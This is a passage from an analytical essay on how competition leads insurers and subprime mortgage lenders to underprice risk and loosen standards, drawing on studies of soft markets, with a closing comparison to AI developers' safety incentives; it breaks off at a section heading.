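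They also rated their reasons for selling the policies on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). They gave an average of 7.3 to the statement that they sold unprofitable policies because competitors were accepting the business, and 6.6 to pressure from customers and brokers, who arrange insurance on customers' behalf. Many felt unable to change the terms or the sales targets that managers had set.

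In Insurance Journal's *Soft Commercial Market Ahead* (2024), Buckle and Carolin trace rising premium targets to good results, which convince managers that they can expand without lowering their standards. When managers see competitors expanding, they fear missing out and raise the targets. Underwriters then make one compromise after another until the losses are too large to ignore.

A company's own controls may not prevent underpricing. Many insurers calculate a technical price, which is the price a policy needs according to the company's pricing tool, and apply special rules to any policy sold for less. This gives an underwriter with a sales target an incentive to lower the technical price. In engineering insurance, the calculation depends partly on judgments, such as how good the contractor is, so a slightly more generous judgment can make an underpriced policy look adequately priced.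 Underwriters from several regions said this had happened, in interviews quoted in *To Manage the Cycle Effectively, Focus on Underwriters' Behavior* (Buckle and Carolin, Insurance Journal, 2024). One manager at a reinsurer said that under pressure "you're going to tweak the tools".

Buckle and Carolin also examined one insurer's engineering business. Market prices kept falling until 2017 or 2018, but the insurer's prices, measured against its own technical prices, stopped falling in 2013 or 2014, when they reached 100%. The underwriters may have started refusing policies priced too low, or they may have adjusted the pricing tool, and the figures don't show which. A manager could therefore find nothing wrong in the company's own measurements while the market was getting worse.

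Several interviewees said they had warned that growth would lose money, and that their managers had ignored or overruled them. If so, the insurer had the right information but did not act on it.

This research makes it plausible that underwriters knowingly accept bad terms, but it gives little evidence of how much of a soft market this behavior explains. It covers one specialty, and the underwriters were looking back on poor results, when it was easy to blame managers and competitors. Buckle and Carolin advise insurers on this problem, so they have a commercial interest in the finding. Owadally and colleagues note that a proper test would require decades of data from many companies, including measurements of factors such as fear and influence.

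Feldblum raises a different objection to psychological explanations. One underwriter may be more optimistic this year than last, but that doesn't explain why ten thousand underwriters across the United States would become optimistic together. The survey suggests that they move together because they watch their competitors and deal with brokers who can take the business elsewhere. Simulations show that such interactions could be enough to produce cycles, though other mechanisms can produce them too. Owadally and colleagues modeled British property insurance with insurers that followed simple rules, and cycles appeared across the whole market. *An agent based model of the automobile insurance market* also produced cycles, without any shortage of capital, from imperfect competition and insurers that did not set prices fully rationally.

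Not all companies respond to the pressure in the same way. Lloyd's reported in *Learning from the best* that the 20 best-performing syndicates, the groups that sell insurance in its market, had an average combined ratio of 93% in 2018, while the worst 20 averaged 133%. Luck and differences in the kinds of insurance they sold explain some of this gap. But Lloyd's also tracked underwriters from 2011 and found that the most profitable quarter made money consistently, while the least profitable quarter kept losing it.

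### Where underpricing is most likely

Most of these pressures exist in any competitive industry. Harrington and Danzon list the conditions that make liability insurance particularly vulnerable to underpricing by companies with little to lose:

- **Guarantees.** Guaranty funds cover part of what a failed insurer owes, so customers have less reason to avoid a weak company.
- **Payment up front, claims years later.** On product liability insurance, the average delay before the insurer pays claims is five years or more.
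- **Losses that fall on third parties.** If the insurer fails and the customer cannot pay either, the injured person bears the loss.
- **Low prices that are hard to detect.** Regulators have great difficulty in recognizing an inadequate price, and in proving that it is inadequate.

The ladder manufacturer's policy shows how these conditions combine. The insurer received its $100,000 at the start and reported a profit for four years, which gave a regulator little reason to object. The roofer had no part in choosing the insurer. If the insurer had failed in year 6 and the manufacturer had also gone out of business, the roofer would have had a permanent injury, an unsettled lawsuit and a claim on the guaranty fund.

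## Which insurers underpriced, and how do we know?

Insurers do not publish what they charge each customer. Even a full list of prices would not show which insurers charged too little, because a $100,000 premium may be cheap for one ladder manufacturer and expensive for another. A low price raises an insurer's loss ratio, but Harrington and colleagues consider a single company's reported loss ratio too noisy to reveal its prices. Loss ratios also differ for reasons other than underpricing. An insurer that pays its claims after ten years earns more interest on the premiums than one that pays after two, so it can break even at a higher loss ratio.

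Economists have therefore looked for two signs of underpricing in an insurer's accounts. The first is rapid growth, as the insurer takes customers from its rivals. The second is initial estimates of claims that later prove too low, either because the insurer was too optimistic or because it concealed the claims it expected.

### Growth followed by bad news

Underpricing would explain both an insurer's growth and its adverse loss development (an upward revision of its first estimate of losses). Either one alone is weak evidence, because the insurer may have grown by hiring good agents or opening offices in new states, and a court ruling may have made every liability claim more expensive. But hiring good agents does not make a company underestimate its claims, and a ruling that comes after the sale cannot have attracted the customers.

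Harrington and colleagues express this in two equations, given here in words:

growth = a₀ − a₁ × price + other influences on growth

loss development = b₀ − b₁ × price + other influences on loss development

Both a₁ and b₁ are positive, so a lower price means more growth and more adverse development. Researchers cannot observe the price, but they can solve the first equation for it and substitute the result into the second:

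loss development = constant + (b₁ ÷ a₁) × growth + other influences

Since b₁ ÷ a₁ is positive, insurers that grew faster should have worse loss development. Suppose each 1% off the price adds 2 points to an insurer's growth and 1 point to its adverse loss development. An insurer that charges 10% less than its rivals will then grow 20 points faster and have 10 points more adverse development. A researcher who has data on growth and loss development, but not on prices, will find half a point of adverse development for each point of growth.

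In real data, the relation will usually look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in growth had nothing to do with price, the estimate would be about half the true ratio. The method is therefore more likely to miss underpricing than to show it where there was none, as long as nothing else raises both growth and loss development. Expanding into a type of liability insurance that later went badly for every insurer selling it could raise both, so the researchers tried to allow for differences in what insurers sold.

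The method also misses any insurer that knowingly charges too little but records an honest estimate of the claims, because that insurer will have nothing to correct later. It detects underpricing only when the insurer was mistaken or concealed it.

### General liability insurance, 1980 to 1982

Harrington and Danzon studied US general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims by people they injure, in the soft market of the early 1980s. They had figures for 238 to 245 insurers a year. For each insurer, they compared the first estimate of a year's claims with the estimate made five years later.

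On average, insurers raised their estimates by 19% for 1980, 29% for 1981 and 39% for 1982. The median increases were 7%, 11% and 20%. A tenth of the insurers more than doubled their estimates for 1981 and for 1982. For each of the three years, a quarter lowered theirs by at least 8%.

Much of the increase was probably bad luck that affected the whole industry. Reinsurers raised their estimates by 43 to 60 points more than otherwise similar insurers, yet they grew no faster, so low prices are an unlikely explanation. Reinsurers often cover only the top part of a large claim, which makes them vulnerable to a general rise in costs. If a reinsurer pays whatever exceeds $1 million, an 18% rise in a claim, from $1.1 million to $1.3 million, triples the reinsurer's share.

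To find out whether some insurers had also charged less than others, Harrington and Danzon looked for characteristics that went with both faster growth and worse loss development. The table gives their estimated differences for 1980, 1981 and 1982, in percentage points. Parentheses mark estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Characteristic | Difference in loss development | Difference in growth |
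|---|---|---|
| 10 points more reinsurance, relative to assets | +16, (+6), +27 | +6, +10, +6 |
| Mutual insurer | −14, −37, −26 | −8, −13, (−3) |
| Insurer with other business, new to general liability | (−15), (−28), (−5) | (−9), +33, +38 |
| Reinsurer | +43, +56, +60 | (0), (−9), (+4) |

Regulators judged an insurer mainly by the obligations it kept after passing some to reinsurers, so an insurer that bought a lot of reinsurance could sell more policies without appearing overextended. A congressional investigation heard that some insurers that later failed had used reinsurance this way to hide low prices and a shortage of capital.

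Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. Insurers with risky customers have good reason to buy more reinsurance and would also suffer more when claims rose. This does not explain why the heavy buyers grew faster even after subtracting the premiums they passed on to reinsurers.

Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, had less adverse development and grew more slowly. Harrington and Danzon expected this because the owners of a mutual are also the customers who would suffer if it failed. Mutuals may also have avoided the riskiest kinds of liability insurance, which would explain why they had less adverse development but not why they grew more slowly. They may also have grown slowly because they cannot raise money by selling shares, but that would hold them back most in an expanding market, and general liability premiums were shrinking relative to the economy.

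New entrants grew faster in some years, but their loss development was no worse than that of other insurers. Harrington and Danzon attributed this faster growth to the normal early expansion of a new business. They concluded that the evidence supported moral hazard, but not inexperience, as a cause of low prices.

Their case against inexperience is the weaker part of that conclusion. The data included only 16 entrants in 1980 and 25 in 1982, and they collected just 2% to 4% of the premiums. New companies also have few loyal customers to lose, so moral hazard should have led them to underprice too. If entrants did charge adequate prices, that counts against both explanations.

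The case for moral hazard is also indirect, because it depends on evidence about reinsurance and ownership. Insurers with large debts relative to their assets, or with more of their money in shares, did not clearly have both faster growth and worse loss development. This may be due to a flaw in the data, since an insurer that understates its future claims also understates its debts, which could make the most reckless companies look safer than they were.

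Harrington and Danzon also tested directly whether insurers with more adverse loss development grew faster. Because development is a noisy sign of price, they used only the part they could predict from an insurer's characteristics, including its reinsurance, debts and investments. An additional 10 points of predicted adverse development was associated with 3.0 points more growth in 1980, 5.3 in 1981 and 1.9 in 1982. Each of these results was unlikely to be due to chance.

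A few insurers strongly influenced these results. When the researchers left out two to four unusual insurers each year, the estimates became 1.6, 8.7 and 3.2 points, and only the last was clearly different from zero. The method also assumes that reinsurance affects growth only through price. If reinsurance helped insurers expand in other ways, the estimates would exaggerate the role of low prices.

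### Medical malpractice insurance, 1994 to 1999

Malpractice insurance is a narrower business than general liability, so differences in what insurers sell are less of a problem. Harrington and colleagues studied 445 firm-years (one insurer's results for one year) from the soft market of 1994 to 1999, using insurers with at least $1 million in malpractice premiums in the previous year. Here they measured loss development as the change in the loss ratio between the insurer's first report and 2002, so a rise from 100% to 112% is 12 points of adverse development.

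The next table shows how many extra points of adverse development went with 10 points more premium growth.

| Insurers | 1994–1996 | 1997–1999 | 1994–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 3.5 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Shrinking or not growing | −3.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| All | −0.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Among growing insurers in 1997 to 1999, when the market was softest, 10 points more growth was associated with about 12 points more adverse development. If there were no real relation, a result this strong would occur less than 1% of the time. The relation in 1994 to 1996 was weaker and only just distinguishable from chance. Every estimate in the other two rows could be due to chance.

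Harrington and colleagues separated the growing insurers because a company that had underpriced a few years earlier might already be turning away customers to save itself, or customers might be avoiding it. Such a company would have bad loss development and little growth, which would hide the relation in the full sample. Harrington had divided insurers the same way in a 2004 study of general liability insurance in the 1990s. That study found the same pattern, strongest among growing insurers and in the softest years. Even so, the malpractice evidence is about expanding companies and doesn't establish a rule for the whole industry.

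Most insurers in the sample did not discover large losses on the policies they sold from 1997 to 1999. The median insurer's loss ratio later fell by about 2 points. The average rose by 9 points because some insurers' ratios rose sharply, by more than 110 points for one in twenty. Some of these figures may have worsened after 2002, since the policies sold in 1999 had developed for only three years by then.

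Insurers that specialized in malpractice seem to have been more careful. Those run by doctors or hospitals earned an average of 93% of their premiums from malpractice insurance, compared with 45% for the others. Among insurers that were growing in 1997 to 1999, those with a malpractice share 48 percentage points higher tended to have about 10 points less growth and 23 points less adverse development. The growth estimate is statistically significant, but the estimate for adverse development falls just short of the usual threshold.

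Specialists probably understand malpractice claims better. They also have more to lose, because many are owned by the doctors they insure. The study could not separate the effects of expertise and ownership, so it leaves open whether the other insurers were inexperienced or reckless. It also did not confirm the main clues from the early 1980s, since neither reinsurance nor mutual ownership was clearly related to growth or loss development. By the 1990s, many insurers founded by doctors had stopped being mutuals, so mutual status no longer reliably indicated who controlled a company.

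Other research on the same market suggests that inexperience may still be part of the explanation. Herring and Litan (2004), in *The Insurance Industry in America*, summarize work by Danzon, Epstein and Johnson, who found that malpractice insurers had set aside too little for claims in the late 1990s. When the market hardened, smaller insurers, especially recent entrants, were more likely to leave. But a small insurer may leave because it has little capital, even if it charged adequate prices.

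### What happened to the insurers that failed?

Researchers can measure an insurer's loss development only if it survives long enough to report its later estimates. The general liability study could include only insurers that lasted five more years, and the malpractice study only those still reporting in 2002. The companies that charged the least may therefore be missing from both studies.

Harrington and Danzon repeated their comparison of growth rates with the failed insurers included and got similar results. They could not repeat the comparison of loss development, because the failed insurers had no later loss estimates.

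Harrington and colleagues identified ten malpractice insurers that failed and stopped reporting before 2002. Three had grown abnormally fast between 1994 and 1999, five had grown abnormally slowly, and two showed no clear difference. (St. Paul, the largest malpractice insurer, which later withdrew from the business, had also grown slowly.) If underpricing and rapid growth ruined the five slow-growing companies, the underpricing and growth must have happened before 1994. Failed insurers have usually underestimated their claims, so including these five would probably have further weakened the relation across all insurers.

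We can't learn much about failures in general from ten companies. Bohn and Hall (1999), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, studied 135 US property and liability insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. In the two years before the year of failure, more than 35% had increased their total premiums by over 50% after inflation. Among 540 solvent insurers of similar size, the share that grew that fast was less than half as large.

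Bohn and Hall suggest that insurers close to failure sell policies as a way to borrow money. An ordinary lender would charge such a company a high interest rate, and regulators might notice if the company sold its investments. Selling policies brings in cash immediately, and customers do not demand a large discount for the risk of failure because the guaranty funds protect them. Long-tailed policies are especially useful because the insurer keeps the money longer.

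The failed insurers that had grown quickly also changed what they sold, which fits the explanation. Long-tailed lines rose from 31% to 70% of their premiums in two years. That share went from 63% to 60% among the other failed insurers, and from 45% to 48% among solvent insurers that had grown just as quickly.

Most of the shift was into liability insurance for individuals, mainly car insurance, rather than for businesses. Guaranty funds usually capped payments at $300,000 to $500,000 per claim, which was enough for most individuals but not for many businesses. An insurer that was merely too optimistic would have had no obvious reason to prefer the customers the funds protected best.

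Bohn and Hall acknowledge that they did not formally test whether the guaranty funds caused the growth. They also had no price data, and more than half of the failed insurers had not grown this fast. Because they started with failures and looked back, their figures do not measure how often rapid growth leads to failure.

### Is premium growth a good warning sign?

An insurer's total premiums can grow because it has more customers or because it charges each of them more. If it raises its prices by 10% and keeps all its customers, it will report 10% growth, although it has become less likely to be underpricing. If it cuts its prices by 10%, it needs over 11% more customers before its total premiums grow.

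Later research suggests that this difference matters. In a study of the short-term effects of growth, Barth and Eckles (2009) found that increases in premiums were associated with falling loss ratios, but increases in the number of claims, which should track the number of customers more closely, were associated with rising loss ratios.

Barth and Eckles then looked at errors in the claims estimates themselves. US regulators require insurers that grow unusually fast to hold extra capital, on the theory that rapid growth leads insurers to underestimate claims. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Growth on Loss Reserve Errors* (2015), they found no relation between the regulators' measure of excessive growth and later errors, but they did find one when they measured growth by the number of claims.

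These findings cast doubt on premium growth as a warning sign, but they do not overturn the earlier studies, which examined soft markets specifically. Malpractice premiums were nearly flat in the late 1990s, so a company whose premiums grew quickly had probably gained customers rather than raised prices. Counting claims is also imperfect, because an insurer that accepts riskier customers will receive more claims too.

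### Who cut prices first, and did the others follow?

Together, the studies make it likely that in each soft market some insurers charged less than their rivals, gained business and later found that their claims would cost more than they had reported. In the early 1980s, these were more often shareholder-owned insurers that relied heavily on reinsurance. In the late 1990s, they were more often companies that sold malpractice insurance as a sideline.

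We can infer from this which insurers were probably cheap, but not which of them cut prices first. The data are annual, and the cheapest company in a given year may have led the price cuts or cut further than the others. The results fit the theory that insurers with little to lose start the cutting, but nobody observed them doing it.

There is even less evidence that sound insurers matched the low prices. Harrington and Danzon showed in a mathematical model that an insurer with valuable customers could have good reason to match a rival's low price, and Harrington and colleagues considered it plausible that this had happened in malpractice insurance. Neither study tested whether it had. This is the most important gap for AI developers, because the fear is that careful companies will lower their standards to match a careless one.

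The method is poorly suited to filling that gap. The sound insurer in the earlier example, which matched its rival's price of 100, kept a customer it already had, so it did not grow. If it recorded an honest estimate of the claims, it would have nothing to revise later. If nine sound insurers partly matched a reckless rival's price, these data could make it look as if only the rival had underpriced. If all nine matched the price in full, the rival would gain no customers from its cut, and even its underpricing would be hard to detect.

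A direct test would need dated price quotes. Researchers could then check whether sound insurers cut prices more for customers who had received a low offer from a rival than for similar customers who had not.

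## Do standards loosen along with prices?

Even dated price quotes would show only part of what an insurer concedes in a soft market, because it can also cover damage it used to exclude, lower the deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays first) or accept customers it used to refuse. These choices resemble an AI developer's safety standard more than price does, because they determine which risks the firm takes on. But insurers' accounts do not record them, so most of the evidence about terms comes from people who negotiate policies. The data on bank lending are better, because US mortgage lenders have to report which applications they reject.

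### The soft market of 2025 and 2026

Commercial insurance prices worldwide fell 5% in the third quarter of 2026, their ninth quarterly fall in a row, according to the broker Marsh (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Property insurance prices fell further, by 12% in the second quarter and 10% in the third, also according to Marsh (Willard, 2026, *Global property insurance rates fall 10% in Q3'26*). Another broker, Willis, put the drop for large property policies at 14.5%. *Large property rates fall 14.5%* (Bolivar, 2026) describes these cuts as the steepest in a decade.

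Reinsurance became cheaper too. An index of worldwide property catastrophe reinsurance prices was down 16% by the July 2026 renewals (Howard, 2026, *Cedents Find Competitive Market Conditions at Midyear Reinsurance Renewals*). In November, reinsurers were facing price cuts of 10% or more at the January 2027 renewals (Green, 2026, *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*).

Reinsurers had plenty of money to compete with. They had record capital and earned a 19.9% return on equity in the first half of the year, according to Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026). Insured losses from natural catastrophes were also 29% below the ten-year average, at $92 billion for January to September, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Fall to Lowest 9-Month Level Since 2019* (2026).

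Prices began falling from a high level, and falling prices alone do not prove underpricing. Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest, said in June that the industry had raised property prices too far a few years earlier and that competitors were now chasing the excess profit (Sclafane 2026, *What Happens to Property Pricing in ’27, Insurance, Reinsurance Execs Ask*). The rating agency S&P expects reinsurance prices to stay under pressure through 2027 but thinks profits will cover the cost of capital, as long as disaster losses stay within reinsurers' budgets (Bender 2026, *Viewpoint*).

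Liability insurance is the main exception. Howard (2026) reports in *Q2 Global Commercial Rates Keep Dropping, Except for Casualty* that casualty insurance, which is mostly liability cover, was the only major line where prices did not fall in the second quarter. The current soft market is therefore mainly in property insurance, where claims usually arrive quickly. The tests for underpricing, however, examined long-tailed liability insurance.

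Even so, bad news can arrive too late to affect that year's prices. In April 2026, the estimated cost of the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge rose from $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Reinsurers had already sold 90% of the affected programs for 2026, so the new estimate could not influence the prices of those programs until 2027.

### Which terms widened, and which held

In the coastal counties most exposed to hurricanes, deductibles for wind damage had long been about 5%, but customers were increasingly negotiating them down to 2% or 3%, Ed Leibrock told Snape (2026) for *Are property insurers repeating past market cycle mistakes?*. Leibrock heads US corporate property insurance at a North American arm of the reinsurer Munich Re.

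This can matter more than the price. Suppose an insurer covers a $10 million hotel with a deductible set as a percentage of the hotel's value. Each year there is a 5% chance of a storm that does $600,000 of damage and a 0.5% chance of one that does $5 million.

| | 5% deductible | 2% deductible |
|---|---|---|
| The owner pays the first | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| The insurer pays after the smaller storm | $100,000 | $400,000 |
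| The insurer pays after the larger storm | $4,500,000 | $4,800,000 |
| Expected claims per year | $27,500 | $44,000 |

The lower deductible raises expected claims by 60%. If the insurer also cuts the premium by 10%, a price index that ignores deductibles will fall by 10%, but the premium per dollar of expected claims will fall by 44%. The effect depends on the mix of storms. If only the larger storm were possible, expected claims would rise by less than 7%.

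Leibrock said that in earlier soft markets, insurers widened their terms only after prices had stopped falling, but that this time prices were falling and terms were widening together. Williamson, however, said that in the June renewals for reinsurance against Florida windstorms, prices fell by a mid-teens percentage but terms largely held.

The two accounts are compatible, because Leibrock was talking about insurance for companies and Williamson about reinsurance for insurers. But each executive was describing a market in which his own company competes. S&P, which sells no insurance, expects reinsurers to face increasing pressure to loosen their terms as well. The earlier survey of engineering underwriters, who rated soft-market terms poorly, also suggests that terms deteriorate when prices fall. Nobody has measured changes in terms as carefully as economists have measured prices.

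Insurers kept at least one set of tighter terms through a later soft market. Malpractice insurers used to sell mainly occurrence policies, which cover injuries during the year no matter when the victim sues, as the ladder manufacturer's policy does. After the crises of the 1970s and 1980s, they moved toward claims-made policies, which cover only claims that arrive during the year. Harrington and colleagues report that about a third of the losses on occurrence policies remain unpaid after five years, compared with about 15% on claims-made policies. Most insurers had switched by the 1990s, so when they competed too hard on price later in that decade, they were mostly selling the narrower claims-made policies.

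The rating agency AM Best doubts that good intentions are enough to preserve underwriting discipline. In *Can Reinsurers Maintain Underwriting Discipline or Will ‘Irrational’ Competition Return?* (Howard, 2026), it recalls that after the 2005 hurricanes, investors founded reinsurers in Bermuda and people in the industry wondered whether better catastrophe models and risk management would make future cycles milder. Many reinsurers nevertheless failed to maintain discipline when competition increased.

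### A standard can loosen by standing still

A firm can take on more risk without changing anything it does. Malpractice premiums stayed almost flat from 1994 to 2000 while insurers' forecasts of claims rose. An insurer that renewed a doctor's policy at the same price and on the same terms therefore took on more risk for the same money.

The insurers' own estimates showed this. Harrington and colleagues used the first estimates of claims, allowing for interest, to put the industry's profit margin at roughly 15% through the 1980s. The margin turned negative after 1990, reached −23% in 1993 and remained negative during the soft market. Insurers may have had some reason not to worry, since their first estimates of claims had been too high for several years. By 1999, however, the later, more accurate estimates showed a worse result than the first ones.

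A record of price changes would show almost nothing unusual in these years, because the change was in the risk. An AI developer's standards could loosen in the same way if it kept its tests and safeguards unchanged while its models became more capable. To tell whether a standard has loosened, an observer needs to compare it with the danger it is meant to control.

### How mortgage lenders behaved in a boom

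A lender's standards show in which applications it approves, and a 1975 law requires most mortgage lenders in US metropolitan areas to publish data on the applications they receive. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) used more than 50 million applications from 2000 to 2006 to study subprime mortgages, which go to riskier borrowers, often with poor or short credit histories. The subprime share of new mortgage lending rose from 9% to 20% over those years.

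The three economists calculated the share of applications that subprime lenders rejected each year in 379 metropolitan areas. They then compared changes within each area, adjusting for house prices, incomes, unemployment and nationwide changes from year to year. If lenders had kept the same standards during the boom, a rise in applications should not have affected the share they rejected.

Subprime lenders rejected about half of all applications on average. The estimates imply that their rejection rate was about 2 percentage points lower when applications in an area doubled, and almost 5 points lower when the number of competing lenders doubled. For prime lenders, who served safer borrowers, the number of competitors made no clear difference, and the rejection rate rose with applications.

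Lenders would also reject fewer people if applicants had become safer. To check for this, the economists used about 5 million applications from 2000 to find out which characteristics led to rejection, then predicted how many later applicants lenders would have rejected by the standards of 2000. Subprime rejections still fell relative to this prediction in areas where applications and competitors increased. The check is imperfect because the data contained no credit scores. But late payments later rose more sharply in the areas where lending had grown fastest up to 2004, which would be unlikely if borrowers there had become safer.

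Easy lending might itself attract applicants, so the economists also predicted applications from the number and income of people moving into each area. Applications and rejections still moved in opposite directions.

Lenders were also less strict where they could pass the risk to someone else. Where the share of loans that lenders sold within a year was 10 percentage points higher, the rejection rate was about 1.2 points lower in 2000 to 2003 and 2.3 points lower from 2004 on. A lender that sells a loan may never bear the loss if the borrower stops paying. Guaranty funds weaken caution in insurance in a similar way.

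In the journal version of the study, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) put more emphasis on credit demand. They found that lenders in areas with fast-growing demand gave less weight to applicants' loan-to-income ratios. A lender can do this without changing its application form or list of criteria.

### Why a careful bank might stop checking

The loosening need not be a mistake. In a 2006 model by Dell'Ariccia and the economist Marquez, summarized by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, each bank knows its own past borrowers but not those of other banks. A bank therefore cannot tell whether an unfamiliar applicant is new to the market or has been rejected elsewhere.

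Suppose one in five new borrowers is a bad risk, and so is every borrower whom another bank has rejected. A good loan earns the bank $1,500, a bad one loses $1,000, and checking an applicant thoroughly costs $500.

| | Quiet market | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers new to the market | 50 | 150 |
| Strangers another bank has rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Bad risks among them | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Profit if the bank checks everyone | $10,000 | $80,000 |
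| Profit if it lends to everyone unchecked | $0 | $100,000 |

In the quiet market, checking is worth the cost. In the boom, the average stranger is safer, so the bank earns more by lending to everyone, and it ends up with 80 bad loans instead of none. In the model, this is the best outcome for banks and borrowers taken together. But it leaves banks with weaker loans and makes a financial crisis more likely, and a crisis also hurts people who neither lent nor borrowed.

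Other theories predict that competition makes banks stricter, because an applicant in a market with more lenders has had more chances to be rejected elsewhere. The reasoning resembles that of the winner's curse. But subprime lenders became less strict as their rivals multiplied, so any extra caution of this kind was too weak to show in the results.

### Fading memories of bad loans

Standards might also slip because nothing has gone wrong for a while. Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, propose that banks gradually lose the ability to recognize a bad loan. Staff who lived through the last wave of defaults leave or are promoted, and those who remain get out of practice. Internal reviewers, regulators and investors also have few recent failures to learn from.

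Berger and Udell tested this on US banks from 1980 to 2000, using more than 200,000 observations of growth in business lending. They took each bank's last bad period to be the year in the past ten when its reserve for loan losses was largest relative to its loans. For each year since then, business lending grew about 0.53 percentage points faster. After five years the difference was 2.65 points, compared with average growth of 6.52%. The relation held in both decades and for banks of every size.

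However, faster lending is only indirect evidence of lower standards, because a bank that has recovered from heavy losses can lend more to creditworthy customers. Berger and Udell controlled for each bank's financial health and for local economic growth, but they could not observe which applicants the bank would have refused a few years earlier.

Berger and Udell's evidence on interest rates is mixed. In one version of the analysis, the smallest banks charged borrowers about 0.05 percentage points less for each year since the banks' last bad period, as one would expect if they had become less careful. Large banks' rates hardly changed. In a survey by the US central bank, senior managers at large banks did not report easing their standards as the bad years receded. Berger and Udell suggest that the easing was unintentional, or that managers were trying to offset it. Another possibility is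 that these banks eased little.

If the theory that fading memory weakens standards is right, a decline might not show up in a bank's written policy or in a sincere report from senior management, because it would occur in the judgments of the people who apply the policy. Some of the engineering underwriters described doing something similar when adjusting a pricing tool's inputs, but they were under pressure to sell. Fading memory would weaken standards even in a bank with no competitors, so evidence that a firm has become less careful is not enough to show that competition was the cause.

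### Do newcomers drag standards down?

The mortgage study also provides evidence on whether established firms loosen their standards to match newcomers, which the insurance data could not show. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues measured the share of each area's applications that went to lenders that had entered the area that year. When newcomers' share of the subprime market was 10 percentage points higher, established subprime lenders' rejection rates were about 1.5 percentage points lower. The effect on established prime lenders was only about 0.2 percentage points and barely distinguishable from chance. For all lenders together, there was no clear effect.

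The economists concluded that newcomers had forced local lenders to lower their standards. High rejection rates did not seem to have attracted the newcomers, since an area's rejection rate in the previous year was almost unrelated to later entry. But in this part of the study they used plain rejection rates, not adjusted for changes in the applicants. If newcomers drew away the weakest applicants, local lenders would have rejected fewer people without lowering their standards.

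This does not contradict the general liability study, in which new insurers had no worse loss development than others. That study tested whether the newcomers themselves had underpriced, while the mortgage study examined how established firms responded to them. Newcomers can put pressure on others without being reckless. The new mortgage lenders included large national institutions, and newcomers paid an average of 2.7% for the money they lent, compared with 2.9% for established lenders. They could afford to offer better terms, and a local lender with higher costs may have had to take more risk to keep up.

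Subprime lenders rejected fewer people where demand was booming, while liability insurers underpriced in the early 1980s, when their market was shrinking relative to the economy. Rapid growth in demand therefore does not remove the pressure to loosen standards, even though it gives every firm more customers to compete for.

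## How far are AI developers in the same position as insurers?

Like liability insurers and subprime lenders, AI developers can leave others to bear much of the loss from a bad risk, and may lose business to a rival if they refuse to take it. But they differ from insurers in ways that could make their standards firmer or weaker. The biggest difference is that a large enough AI accident would hit every developer at once.

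### Who pays, and when

Some AI harms appear as soon as a developer releases a model, but a model that helps someone design a weapon might do its damage years later. Long-tailed insurance has similar delays, but victims of an AI harm may have more trouble showing who was at fault than a roofer who fell off a ladder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that model developers, application builders and users share the responsibility.

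Many of the people harmed by an AI product would not be the ones who chose it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, gives the example of software that assesses defendants before trial, whose biases are more likely to harm the accused than the institution that bought it. The paper also points out that a company may give too little weight to catastrophic failures because it cannot pay out more than it has.

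Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $5 billion because they can lose no more than the company is worth. A $20 billion safeguard that removes the risk would save society five times its cost but leave the shareholders $15 billion worse off on average. Like the insurer with no capital, they have an incentive to take the risk because others would bear most of the loss.

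A court might not make the developer pay even that much, because people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in proving their case. The European Union acknowledged this both in its revised Product Liability Directive and in a proposed AI Liability Directive that it did not adopt, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Even stricter liability would not necessarily lead to more spending on safety. In a model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), liability gives companies a reason to invest in safety but reduces the profits that pay for it. In one version of the model, the provider charges its business customers higher fees and nothing else changes.

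AI has no equivalent of insurance guaranty funds, but a government might rescue a failing developer, which would also limit the cost of recklessness. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.)

### What customers can judge

Askell and her co-authors compare buyers of AI to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the aircraft's software. The comparison fits some dangers better than others. A company that buys a coding model will notice if it deletes files, and can switch to a rival. It cannot easily find out how reliably the model refuses a stranger's request for help with a biological weapon, and it has little reason to pay for that protection. Customers therefore push developers to maintain only some parts of their safety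 standards.

The kind of customer also affects demand for safety. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that developers' commercial strategies may increase or reduce users' demand for safety and security. For example, a developer that sells mainly to hospitals will probably face more questions about safety than one that offers a free, ad-supported chatbot.

### The most optimistic developer

Developers, like insurers, have to estimate risks privately. Suppose five developers are considering releasing the same new kind of model, which has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Their estimates are 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and each will release the model if it thinks the risk is below 2%. The estimates are right on average, but the developer with the lowest estimate releases the model, even though the true risk is more than twice the limit they all set.

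This resembles the winner's curse, which Trout lists among the AI industry's problems, along with overconfidence. But when an insurer wins an underpriced policy, its rivals escape the loss, whereas in the AI example the disaster would also harm the four developers that held back.

Uncertainty can also make developers wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing a possibly unsafe technology now and testing it for another period. The first to release gains market share. If testing is accurate, the firms may be jointly better off waiting, yet both may release early for fear of coming second. If testing is poor and their technologies are very similar, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens. Competition then delays releases, although the firm that waits relies on its rival's customers to discover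 any danger.

### The cost of falling behind

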